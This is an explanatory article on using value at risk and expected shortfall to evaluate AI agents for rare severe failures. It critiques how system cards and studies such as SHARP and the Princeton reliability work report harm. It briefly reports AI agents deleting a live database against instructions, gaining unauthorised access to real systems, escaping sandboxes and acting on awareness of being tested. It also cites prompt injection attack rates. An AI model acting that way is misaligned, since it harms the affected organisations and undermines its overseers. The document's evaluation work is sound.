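# Tail-risk measures for evaluating AI systems for rare severe failures

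## How an AI system's failures become a loss distribution

A tail-risk measure is a number that summarises how bad the worst outcomes of an uncertain activity are. Banks and insurers use these measures because a portfolio can earn money in almost every year and ruin its owner in one. A similar problem arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, issuing refunds or sending email. An agent may pass almost every test and still do grave harm once in ten thousand tasks. Applying a tail-risk measure to an agent requires a loss distribution, which lists the amounts of harm that one use can cause and the probability of each.

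Suppose agent A does harm of size 10 on 2% of its tasks, while agent B does harm of size 10 on 0.9% of its tasks and harm of size 1,100 on 0.01%. All their other tasks are harmless. Over 10,000 tasks, A causes on average 200 losses of 10, and B causes 90 losses of 10 and one of 1,100. Both totals are 2,000, so both agents have a mean loss of 0.20 per task, and someone who looks only at the mean has no reason to prefer either. Someone who looks only at the failure rate will prefer B, which fails on 0.91% of tasks against A's 2%, even though only B can cause a disaster. A loss of 10 might be a mistaken refund, and a loss of 1,100 might be the deletion of a company's live database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes such a deletion by an AI assistant from the software firm Replit, which had been instructed not to do it.

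### Loss, quantile and tail

The loss, L, measures the harm done in one unit of use. A loss of zero means no harm, and larger losses are worse. L is unknown before the task runs, so it is a random variable whose distribution gives the probability of each value it can take.

| Loss on one task | Probability for agent A | Probability for agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99.09% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.9% |
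| 1,100 | 0% | 0.01% |

The mean is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. For A, that is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20. For B, it is 0.009 × 10 + 0.0001 × 1,100 = 0.09 + 0.11 = 0.20. More than half of B's mean comes from an event that happens on one task in ten thousand.

If 10,000 tasks are sorted from the smallest loss to the largest, the quantile at level α is the smallest loss that at least a share α of them do not exceed. At α = 0.95, the quantile is zero for both agents because well over 95% of their tasks cause no loss. At α = 0.99995, it is 10 for A and 1,100 for B.

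The tail is the worst 1 − α share of cases, where α is the confidence level. At α = 0.99, the tail holds the worst 100 of the 10,000 tasks. A's tail consists of 100 losses of 10. B's tail consists of one loss of 1,100, 90 losses of 10, and nine tasks that did no harm. Value at risk is the quantile at the edge of the tail, and expected shortfall is the average loss inside it.

### Which harms count

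The figures 10 and 1,100 are assumed. In a real evaluation, somebody has to decide which events receive a loss above zero, and published lists of harms differ. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, first labels a record of an agent's actions safe or unsafe, then sorts the unsafe ones into ten kinds of consequence, such as privacy harm, financial harm and "functional and opportunity harm". *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark built from similar records, lists physical, financial, privacy, psychological, reputational and societal harm. Wasting a user's afternoon is plainly a harm on the longer list but arguably not on the shorter one. The categories also don't measure severity, since a leaked phone number and a leaked hospital register are both privacy harms.

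Evaluators must also choose whether to count failures or damage. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, separates the two. A safeguard can stop a failure before it reaches anyone, and a system can do harm while working as intended or because somebody misuses it. In Rabanser and colleagues' example of a failure without damage, an airline's agent skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference, and the caller is the real account holder. An evaluator who counts damage records a loss of zero. Rabanser and colleagues still count the violation, because a stranger who guessed a booking reference could exploit the same shortcut. That is reasonable, but L then measures potential harm instead of actual harm.

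Srivastava defines incremental loss as the loss with the AI system minus the loss under a stated baseline, such as the previous way of doing the work. Incremental loss can be negative, for instance when an agent makes fewer billing errors than the office it replaced. The losses of agents A and B cannot fall below zero, so they measure only harm, and any such benefit needs a separate calculation.

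### Who grades severity, and on what scale

Another language model does much of the current grading, reading the record of a run and assigning a score. In other cases the developer grades its own incidents. Srivastava ranks evidence by how independent its producer is of the people who build the system, from level I0, where the building team assesses itself, to I3, where an external party has no commercial stake in the result. An independent grade can still be wrong, as Srivastava also says, but readers should know who judged an incident to be minor.

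The type of scale limits which statistics can be calculated from the grades. Grades such as low, medium and high rank events by severity, but they don't show whether one high-severity event is as bad as two medium ones or two thousand. A mean requires a ratio scale, on which a loss of 1,100 is 110 times as bad as a loss of 10. A quantile requires only an order, because relabelling the losses without changing their order leaves the same case at that quantile.

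Srivastava therefore allows expected losses only for harms with a ratio scale, such as money, hours of outage or number of people affected. For harms that can only be graded, the proposal is to state the probability of reaching at least a given grade. Srivastava does not put a price on privacy, dignity or injury to add them to financial losses. The drawback is that each agent has a separate loss distribution for each kind of harm, and two agents may rank differently from one kind to another.

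Combining dollars, leaked records and broken arms into a single L requires weighting them against each other, and the result can depend heavily on the weights. If B's disaster were scored at 2,000 instead of 1,100, B's mean loss would be 0.29 and A would look clearly better. If it were scored at 500, B's mean loss would be 0.14 and B would look clearly better. The ranking by mean therefore depends on the severity assigned to an event that the evaluator may never have seen. Srivastava would use a tail measure only where somebody can defend the loss distribution, and would otherwise describe severe but plausible scenarios without inventing a tail figure. That is a sensible default, although *R-BED* is a specification with a synthetic worked example, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

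### The unit of exposure

Each draw of L covers one unit of exposure, which may be a query, a task, a complete agent run or a year of deployment. A probability means little unless this unit is stated. Agent B's disaster has a probability of 0.01% per task. If B performs 10,000 tasks a year and each carries the same independent risk, the probability of at least one disaster in the year is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Both figures are correct, but the per-task figure makes disaster seem much less likely.

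The same arithmetic applies within a single run. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) starts from a hazard h, the probability of a harmful action at one step, and gives the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps as

1 − (1 − h)^T.

With h = 0.0001, the probability of at least one harmful action is 0.995% in a run of 100 steps and 1.98% in a run of 200, so doubling the length slightly less than doubles the risk. The paper describes the growth as faster than linear, which contradicts its own formula. The formula assumes that h is the same at every step. The paper warns that harmful actions are too rare to give stable base rates, and that attackers work to make past estimates of h obsolete.

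Even with the unit fixed, the choice of denominator can change a rate by orders of magnitude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude, the company's family of models, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were working on security exercises they had been told were simulations, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in transcripts that this scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe.

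Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is lower because its denominator includes a vast number of transcripts in which Claude had little or no opportunity to attack anything, not because the models behaved better. Someone deciding whether to run another security exercise needs the narrower denominator, but the wider one may be useful for estimating the burden of such incidents across all of a company's activity.

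### How developers report failures in 2026

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and most of those results are rates. A common one is the attack success rate, often for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The unit of exposure matters here too. If 0.41% were the chance of success on each attempt, and attempts succeeded independently, an attacker with 200 tries would get through about 56% of the time. If it were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the attacker would succeed 0.41% of the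 time. Under either reading, an attack that made the agent print a harmless message counts the same as one that made it hand over passwords.

Another common figure is the share of runs or scenarios with a violation. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off, the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that these actions affected real people and organisations. The mildest of the nine runs contributes as much to the 21% as the worst. Reported improvements have the same limitation. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the newer Mythos 5.2 has a lower tendency to break out of sandboxes, the closed environments in which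 developers run tests. Fewer escapes would mean less frequent violations, but would not show how much harm a remaining escape could do.

Evaluators sometimes grade severity but report only how many cases fall above or below a cutoff. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade agents' proposed actions from 0 to 3 for the likelihood and severity of their risks. An agent passed a test case only if its action scored 3, meaning completely safe. Pass rates over 328 cases ranged from 4.8% to 25.6%, with a slightly careless action and a ruinous one counted as the same failure. The Mythos 5.2 system card applies a similar cutoff, though to a trait that is not itself a harm. As cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a judge model scored from 1 to 10 how far the model's awareness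 of being tested shaped its choices, and Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more. That percentage would have been the same if all of those transcripts had scored 10.

Severity grades do appear in these documents, mostly in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives rates of harmless responses and of refusals, and reports that the company found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour as "very unlikely". The report also discusses catastrophic harm separately from expected harm, a distinction that is lost in a mean. But grades such as "low" and "somewhat likely" can't be multiplied, and readers can't check whether two companies mean the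 same thing by them.

In the September 2026 system card covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that one class of unwanted behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model), but gives no severity for it. Agent B's disaster happens at a rate of 0.01%, so a rate of that size could reflect a handful of trivial shortcuts or a loss of 1,100 like B's. Anthropic does add that the behaviour served to finish the user's task and that monitoring found no overtly malicious actions. In another incident, the model exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated "low severity" without giving a rate. A loss distribution needs both the rate and the severity of the same events. It also needs a suitable unit, since one agent task can take many completions. With 100 completions to a task, a rate just under 0.01% per completion could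 mean trouble in almost 1% of tasks.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues combined frequency and severity in one figure, as part of a wider effort to measure agents' reliability separately from how often they succeed. The February 2026 version of the study covers 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 18 months, and a later conference version covers 15 models over 24 months.

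The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA supplied 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and its airline tasks let an agent change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the data format. They scored the agents on consistency across repeated attempts, robustness to these changes, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matched its success) and safety.

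For the safety score, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked the record of each run for breaches of a list of constraints. On τ-bench, the constraints covered unauthorised changes, wrong transaction amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to pressure to bend the airline's policy. GPT-4o also rated the severity of errors from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted these ratings into weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity. The conversion is milder than GPT-4o's instructions, which label a score of 6 to 8 "high" and give exposure of personal data as an example. In the calculation, scores above 5.5 and up to 8 count as medium, and only scores above 8, labelled "critical" in the instructions, receive the full weight. When a task contains several violations, the worst one sets the task's weight.

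Two quantities then make up the score:

- S_comp, compliance, is the share of tasks without a violation.
- S_harm is 1 minus the mean weight of the tasks that do contain a violation.

The safety score is

R_Saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp) × (1 − S_harm).

The first bracket is the probability of a violation, and the second is the mean severity when there is one. Their product is the mean severity over all tasks, with clean tasks counted as zero, so R_Saf is one minus an expected loss. Srivastava's central formula has the same structure, with an extra factor for the chance that a failure gets past the safeguards and becomes harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* also uses this structure, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how far the damage spreads. With severities on the scale of the running example, all such formulas give agents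 A and B the same value.

Suppose a judge using the Princeton weights grades a loss of 10 as low and a loss of 1,100 as high. Agent A's expected severity is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, for a safety score of 0.995. Agent B's is 0.009 × 0.25 + 0.0001 × 1 = 0.00235, for a score of 0.99765. B gets the higher safety score even though it can cause a disaster, because the highest weight is only four times the lowest while the losses differ by a factor of 110. The two scores would be equal if B's disaster had a weight of 27.5. A narrow scale may matter little on τ-bench, where a bad outcome is typically a wrong refund or a leaked booking, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that can delete a database.

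The paper calls safety violations "inherently a tail phenomenon" and gives the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. It therefore leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, which is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and treats any deterioration in safety as a separate hard constraint. This stops a good consistency score from making up for a bad safety score. But the safety score is itself an average, so the agent in the example scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of its tasks.

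The project's other documents explain the exclusion differently. Princeton's *Methodology*, the guide to its online dashboard, says safety is about broken constraints, not how reliably a system performs tasks. The blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan in *New Paper* says the team is still working out how to measure safety.

Accuracy rose substantially over the period, while overall reliability improved only modestly. Newer models broke constraints less often, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind on τ-bench. The researchers caution that their safety findings depend on a language model's judgement and that two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do. Besides the single score, they plot the average number of violations per evaluation run at each level of severity. The plot is more useful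 than the score for studying the tail because it separates rare severe violations from common mild ones, much as aviation regulators set a frequency limit for each class of failure. A reader could build a rough loss distribution from it.

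## Value at risk and expected shortfall on the same two agents

An evaluator who has a loss distribution, even a rough one, still has to choose a number to describe its tail. Banks and insurers most often use value at risk and expected shortfall. At the 99% level, agent A has the higher value at risk, but agent B has the higher expected shortfall.

### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the quantile of the loss at confidence level α:

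VaR_α(L) = min{ x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ α }.

VaR at level α is the smallest loss for which the probability of losing that much or less is at least α. Agent A causes no loss on 98% of tasks and a loss of 10 on the other 2%, so its 99% VaR is 10. Agent B causes no loss on 99.09% of tasks, so its 99% VaR is 0.

Raising the level captures B's loss of 1,100 only once the level exceeds 99.99%. At 99.9%, B's VaR is 10, the same as A's. At 99.99% it is still 10, because B's losses of 0 and 10 together account for exactly 99.99% of tasks. Up to that level, B's VaR would be the same even if the disaster caused a loss of 1,100,000.

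Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this a very serious shortcoming, since VaR gives only a lower bound on the losses in the tail. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) makes the same objection in terms of safety, noting that VaR limits how often an agent does worse than a stated level, but not how much worse. One advantage of VaR for AI evaluation is that evaluators can report it even for grades such as low, medium and high, because it is a quantile.

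### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall (ES), the average loss inside the tail, is formally the average of VaR over all levels above α:

ES_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫_α^1 VaR_u(L) du.

For B at 99%, the integral has three pieces. VaR is 0 for levels between 99% and 99.09%, 10 between 99.09% and 99.99%, and 1,100 from there to 100%. Multiplying each value by the width of its interval gives

0 × 0.0009 + 10 × 0.009 + 1,100 × 0.0001 = 0.20,

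and dividing by 0.01 gives an ES of 20. A's VaR is 10 at every level above 98%, so its 99% ES is 10.

Counting tasks gives the same answers. In 10,000 tasks, B's worst 100 cause a total loss of 2,000, an average of 20 per task, and A's cause 1,000, an average of 10. At 99.9%, the tail holds only the worst ten tasks. A's ten cause a loss of 10 each. B's ten cause one loss of 1,100 and nine of 10, which total 1,190 and give an ES of 119.

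| Level α | VaR of A | VaR of B | ES of A | ES of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 119 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,100 |

The disagreement comes from the shape of these distributions. If losses follow a normal distribution, both measures equal the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and Rockafellar and Uryasev note that minimising VaR, ES or the variance then gives the same solution. The losses of an agent that is harmless on 99% of tasks and ruinous on one in ten thousand are very far from normally distributed.

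Many papers call ES conditional value at risk (CVaR), and some use α for the size of the tail instead of the confidence level. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) uses α for the tail size and counts losses as negative numbers, so its ES at level 0.01 is the 99% ES here.

### Why tied losses need care

A common shortcut defines ES as the mean of losses at or above VaR, E[L | L ≥ VaR_α(L)]. Srivastava writes it this way in *R-BED*. The shortcut is correct when losses vary continuously, so that no single value has a positive probability. It can be badly wrong when many cases have a loss exactly equal to VaR, as happens when harms are graded or when most tasks cause no harm.

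Averaging all losses at or above VaR can badly understate expected shortfall, as it does for agent B at the 99% level. B's VaR is 0 and every task has a loss of at least 0, so this shortcut averages all 10,000 tasks and returns the ordinary mean, 0.20. The correct figure is 20. For agent A, the shortcut happens to give the right answer, 10. An evaluator who relied on it would conclude that A's tail is fifty times as bad as B's, when B's is twice as bad as A's.

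Replacing "at least VaR" with "more than VaR" does not solve the problem. For B at 99%, the average of all losses above 0 is 0.20/0.0091, or about 22, which is too high. A has no losses above 10, so there is nothing to average. At 99.9%, "at least VaR" gives B about 22 and "more than VaR" gives about 1,100, while the correct value is 119.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's remedy is to split the tied cases and admit only as many as the tail has room for. When some losses lie above VaR, this gives

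ES_α = λ × VaR_α + (1 − λ) × E[L | L > VaR_α], where λ = (P(L ≤ VaR_α) − α)/(1 − α).

The weight λ is the share of the tail that the tied cases fill. For B at 99.9%, λ = (0.9999 − 0.999)/0.001 = 0.9, so ES = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,100 = 119.

Splitting ties also keeps ES stable when α changes slightly. If an evaluator moves α from 99% to 99.1%, B's ES rises from 20 to about 22.1, while its VaR jumps from 0 to 10 and the shortcut jumps from 0.20 to about 22. Acerbi and Tasche show that the shortcut can also violate subadditivity, the condition that the combined risk of two exposures is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

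Acerbi and Tasche avoid the word "conditional" for this reason. The 99% tail of B contains nine of the 9,909 harmless tasks, and no condition on the size of the loss could select those nine and leave out the rest. In practice, an evaluator with 10,000 graded runs can still sort them by loss and average the worst 100, even if runs on both sides of the cutoff have the same loss. Acerbi and Tasche prove that this average approaches the true ES as the number of independent runs grows.

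### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definitions above find the edge of the tail first and then average beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to do both at once:

ES_α(L) = min over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/(1 − α) }.

One way to read it is to suppose that an operator sets aside a reserve c for each task and pays a penalty whenever the loss exceeds the reserve. At α = 0.99 the penalty is 100 times the overrun. Raising the reserve by one unit costs 1 and saves P(L > c)/(1 − α) in expected penalties. It is worth raising as long as the chance of an overrun is greater than 1 − α, and this stops being true at VaR. The best reserve is therefore VaR, and the total cost at that reserve is ES. (If several reserves are equally good, VaR is the smallest.)

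For agent A at 99%, a reserve of 0 gives a total of 100 × 0.20 = 20, and a reserve of 10 gives 10 + 0 = 10, so the minimum is 10, at a reserve of 10. For agent B, a reserve of 0 gives 20, and a reserve of 10 gives 10 + 100 × 0.0001 × 1,090 = 20.9, so the minimum is 20, at a reserve of 0. The minimum totals are the ES figures in the table, and the reserves that produce them are the VaR figures.

The formula is useful for choosing among many options, such as portfolios of shares, to make ES as small as possible, though it isn't needed to evaluate two agents with three possible losses. The shortcut has no such formula. The formula lets an optimiser adjust the option and the reserve c together. Otherwise the optimiser would have to find VaR afresh for every option, and VaR can behave erratically as the options change. If the loss is a convex function of the choice and the set of available choices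 is also convex, the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the global one. With a finite set of simulated losses and a loss that is linear in the choice, it becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly even for large portfolios. The original version covered only continuous losses, and the 2002 paper extended it to distributions with ties.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) applies the formula to language models. It uses the formula to adjust a filter on a model's candidate responses, aiming to control the ES of toxicity as prompts keep arriving. In the experiment, one classifier screened the responses and a second stood in for the human ratings that defined the true loss. If the filter rejected every candidate, the model gave no answer and the loss counted as zero.

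### When failures are rarer than the tail

In the table, A and B have the same ES at 95% and at 98%, although only B can cause a disaster. The reason is a simple identity, and it matters more for AI evaluation than any other property of ES. Suppose that losses are never negative and that harm of any kind occurs in at most a 1 − α share of cases. Then

ES_α(L) = E[L]/(1 − α).

The tail contains every harmful case, and harmless cases make up the rest. The total loss in the tail therefore equals the total loss overall, and ES divides that total by the size of the tail. Because VaR_u is zero at every level u up to α, its integral from α to 1 equals its integral from 0 to 1, which is the mean.

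In a special case of Acerbi and Tasche's risky bond example, a bond loses N with probability p, where p is smaller than the tail probability. Its expected shortfall is Np divided by the tail probability.

The identity means that if all the systems fail less often than 1 − α, ES ranks them as the mean does, while VaR is 0 for all of them and does not rank them. Suppose a third agent loses 20 on 1% of tasks and nothing on the rest. Its mean loss is 0.20 and its 99% ES is 20, the same as B's, so the 99% ES does not distinguish an agent that never loses more than 20 from one that may delete a database. At 99.9%, the third agent's ES is still 20, while B's rises to 119.

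Banks seldom face this problem. The levels in common use are 90%, 95% and 99% (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), and a trading desk may lose money on nearly half its days, so its worst 1% of days are all losses. An AI agent may do harm on far fewer than 1% of its tasks. Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access found three incidents. If nothing else in those transcripts did harm, the worst 1% would contain those three and about 1,407 harmless transcripts, and the 99% ES would be exactly 100 times the mean. The level would have to exceed roughly 99.998% for ES to add any information to the mean.

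Choosing α therefore has to start from the failure rate. If a system does harm on a share f of tasks, its ES differs from a rescaled mean only when α is greater than 1 − f. α also has a useful upper limit, because ES equals the worst possible loss once the tail is no wider than the probability of that loss. For B, the useful levels lie between 99.09% and 99.99%. A has no such range, because its ES is a rescaled mean up to 98% and equals its maximum loss of 10 from there on. A narrower tail also leaves fewer observed cases to average, which makes the estimate less certain.

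A useful check is the share of all expected harm that falls inside the tail, (1 − α) × ES_α/E[L]. At 99% this is 50% for A and 100% for B. When the share is 100%, ES is just the mean divided by 1 − α. At 99.9% B's share is 59.5%, so ES is no longer a fixed multiple of the mean. The check also shows that adding trivial harms does not fix a badly chosen level. Suppose B also caused a loss of 0.01 on a further 5% of its tasks. Harm would then occur on almost 6% of tasks, and ES at 99% would no longer be exactly 100 times the mean. But it would still be very close, because more than 99.7% of the expected harm would still lie in the tail.

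The identity depends on zero being the lowest possible loss. Srivastava's incremental loss, which compares an AI system with the process it replaced, can be negative. Savings on ordinary tasks then lower the mean but may fall outside the tail that ES averages, so two systems with equal ES can have quite different means.

The same reasoning applies to training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single model that users can set to different CVaR levels when they run it. In tests on three benchmarks, it closely matched models trained separately for each level. The paper leaves open how a user should choose the level, α, and suggests that future work might base it on data about people's behaviour or preferences. The failure rate is also relevant to this choice, because if the loss is zero on all but one output in a thousand, training to reduce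 the model's 95% ES has the same objective as training to reduce its mean loss.

### SHARP

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, rank language models by the 95% ES of social harm, which they call CVaR95. They collected one response to each of 901 socially sensitive prompts from each of 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 judged the responses, with the names of the tested models hidden. The first two were also among the tested models, so they graded their own responses too. The judges assessed each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and epistemic unreliability, which covers unsound factual claims. For each kind of harm, the researchers combined the judges' assessments into a score h between 0 and 1, using a formula that leans towards the most severe assessment.

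They then merged the four scores into one:

H = 1 − (1 − h_bias)(1 − h_fairness)(1 − h_ethics)(1 − h_epistemic).

The formula has the form of the probability that at least one of four independent failures occurs, although the researchers stress that H is not a calibrated probability. Finally, they converted H into what they call cumulative log-risk, −ln(1 − H), with a tiny constant added inside the logarithm to keep the result finite when H is 1. The 95% ES averages log-risk over roughly the worst 45 prompts for each model. These are six of the 11 results:

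| Model | Mean log-risk | 95% ES of log-risk | 95% ES of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

The published averages don't support the tail-exposure part of the headline finding, which is that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure and volatility. For every pair among the 11 models whose 95% ES differs by a factor of two or more, the means differ by a factor of at least 2.8. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, has about twice the ES of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nearly three times its mean.

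The models also rank in almost the same order by mean and by 95% ES. The only difference is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a higher ES. The paper uses a different pair, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, as its example of a decision that changes with the measure, but they rank seventh and eighth on both measures in its table. Changing α from 95% to 90% or 97.5% alters the ranking about as much as replacing ES with the mean.

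This agreement arose because the models that did worse on typical prompts also tended to do worse on the worst prompts. It does not follow from the rare-failure identity. The worst 5% of prompts account for between 19% and 54% of each model's total log-risk, so ES could have ranked the models differently. The finding is useful, but it provides little evidence about agents like B, whose disasters would probably not appear among 901 prompts.

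### What averaging log-risk changes

Because SHARP takes the logarithm of 1 − H, the remaining safety, it stretches the top of the scale. Rises in H from 0 to 0.9, from 0.9 to 0.99, and from 0.99 to 0.999 each add 2.3 units of log-risk.

The researchers chose the log-risk scale because values of H bunch up near 1. A response that scores 0.7 on all four kinds of harm already has an H of 0.992, which leaves little room to distinguish it from anything worse. That is a fair reason to use another scale, but the choice greatly affects the results. The worst model's tail average is 29% higher than the best model's when measured in H (0.998 against 0.772), but about five times as high when measured in log-risk.

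The choice of scale can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model's two worst responses both have an H of 0.97, while another's have 0.94 and 0.999. The first model has the higher average H, 0.97 against 0.9695, but the lower average log-risk, 3.5 against 4.9. The same reversal occurs in SHARP's results, where Qwen3 has a higher tail average than Gemini 2.5 Pro in log-risk but a lower one in H. Both gaps are well within sampling error, so the reversal is not evidence about which model is safer.

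VaR does not have this weakness. Converting H to log-risk preserves the order of the responses, so the same response marks the 95% level on either scale. ES averages the scores, so it is meaningful only if the distances between them are. Abhishek and colleagues describe both H and log-risk as ordinal, which means that only the order of the scores is meaningful. If so, the 95% VaR is easier to defend than their main measure, the 95% ES. Justifying the ES would require evidence that an increase in H from 0.99 to 0.999 does as much harm as an increase from 0 to 0.9.

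SHARP also uses the shortcut to define CVaR. It combines scores from three judges, so there are probably few ties near the 95% level and the error is likely to be small. The error could be large if someone applied the same definition to whole-number severity grades.

### Applying the measures to loss scenarios

Another proposal is to calculate tail measures from simulated losses in money or time, whose averages have a clear meaning. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) divides a business process into stages and gives each stage a distribution of losses or delays. The worked example is a logistics chain of demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery. The analyst replaces one stage's distribution with one that represents an AI system, simulates the whole chain many times, and compares VaR and ES with and without AI.

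Because there is little data on AI failures, Perrier borrows distributions from similar technology, such as older warehouse robots. In one version, the analyst adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure, whose size Z is drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts estimate ε and the heaviness of the tail until real data are available.

The two measures respond very differently to that addition. In a single stage where ε is 0.1% and the extreme failures are worse than nearly anything the stage otherwise produces, the 99% VaR hardly moves, because the new failures occupy only a tenth of the tail. They add ε × E[Z]/(1 − α) to the 99% ES. Both ε and E[Z] are expert guesses, and the contribution depends on their product, so halving the probability while doubling the average size leaves it unchanged. If Z is so heavy-tailed that its mean is infinite, ES is infinite as well, while VaR remains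 finite.

*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) starts from FAIR, a method for estimating the financial cost of cybersecurity incidents. Analysts estimate the frequency and cost of a scenario, and a simulation turns their estimates into a distribution of annual losses. In the paper's example, data poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data) produces a biased ranking algorithm, with an expected annual loss of $55,884. The paper reports an "AI-VaR" as the interval between the 10th and 90th percentiles, on the grounds that the simulated distribution is unstable near its limits. This may be reasonable for setting a budget, but the interval excludes the worst tenth of simulated years, which is the part that matters for rare severe failures, so an agent that ruined its owner once in twenty years could have the same AI-VaR as one that never did.

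## The coherence axioms and whether they hold for harm done by AI

Value at risk and expected shortfall rank the two agents in opposite orders at the 99% level, and comparing more agents would not show which measure to trust. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) instead sets out four properties that a measure of financial risk ought to have, and calls a measure coherent if it has all four. It then examines the methods that exchanges and regulators used, along with quantile-based methods such as value at risk.

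The four properties, or axioms, were designed for financial losses. These are all measured in the same unit, and a bank can set cash aside to cover them. Harm done by an AI agent may lack both features, so each axiom needs to be checked again before anyone relies on it.

### The four axioms

A risk measure ρ assigns one number to an uncertain loss, and a higher number means more risk. In the table, L₁ and L₂ are the losses from two exposures, m is a fixed amount, and k is a multiplier of zero or more.

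| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L₁ ≤ L₂ in every case, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂) | An agent that never does more harm than another is not rated riskier |
| Translation invariance | ρ(L + m) = ρ(L) + m | A certain extra loss of m adds exactly m to the risk |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kL) = kρ(L) | Multiplying every loss by k multiplies the risk by k |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) | Two exposures held together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks |

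The mean and expected shortfall satisfy all four. Value at risk satisfies all except subadditivity.

An axiom can break down for AI in two ways. The measure may lack the property, as value at risk lacks subadditivity, and the remedy is a better measure. Or the operation in the axiom, such as adding m to a loss, may correspond to nothing anyone can do to an AI system, in which case the remedy is to use the same measure differently.

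### Monotonicity and average severity

Monotonicity is the hardest axiom to argue with. It says that an agent's risk score should not improve if its behaviour gets worse on some tasks and better on none. A common way of reporting severity violates this axiom.

Rabanser and colleagues leave clean tasks out of their harm score, S_harm (1 minus the average severity weight), to separate how bad violations are from how often they occur. Suppose an agent commits ten high-severity violations in 1,000 tasks. Each has a weight of 1, so the harm score is 0, the worst possible. Now suppose the agent also commits mild violations, with a weight of 0.25, on 90 tasks that used to be clean. The average weight falls to

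(10 × 1 + 90 × 0.25)/100 = 0.325,

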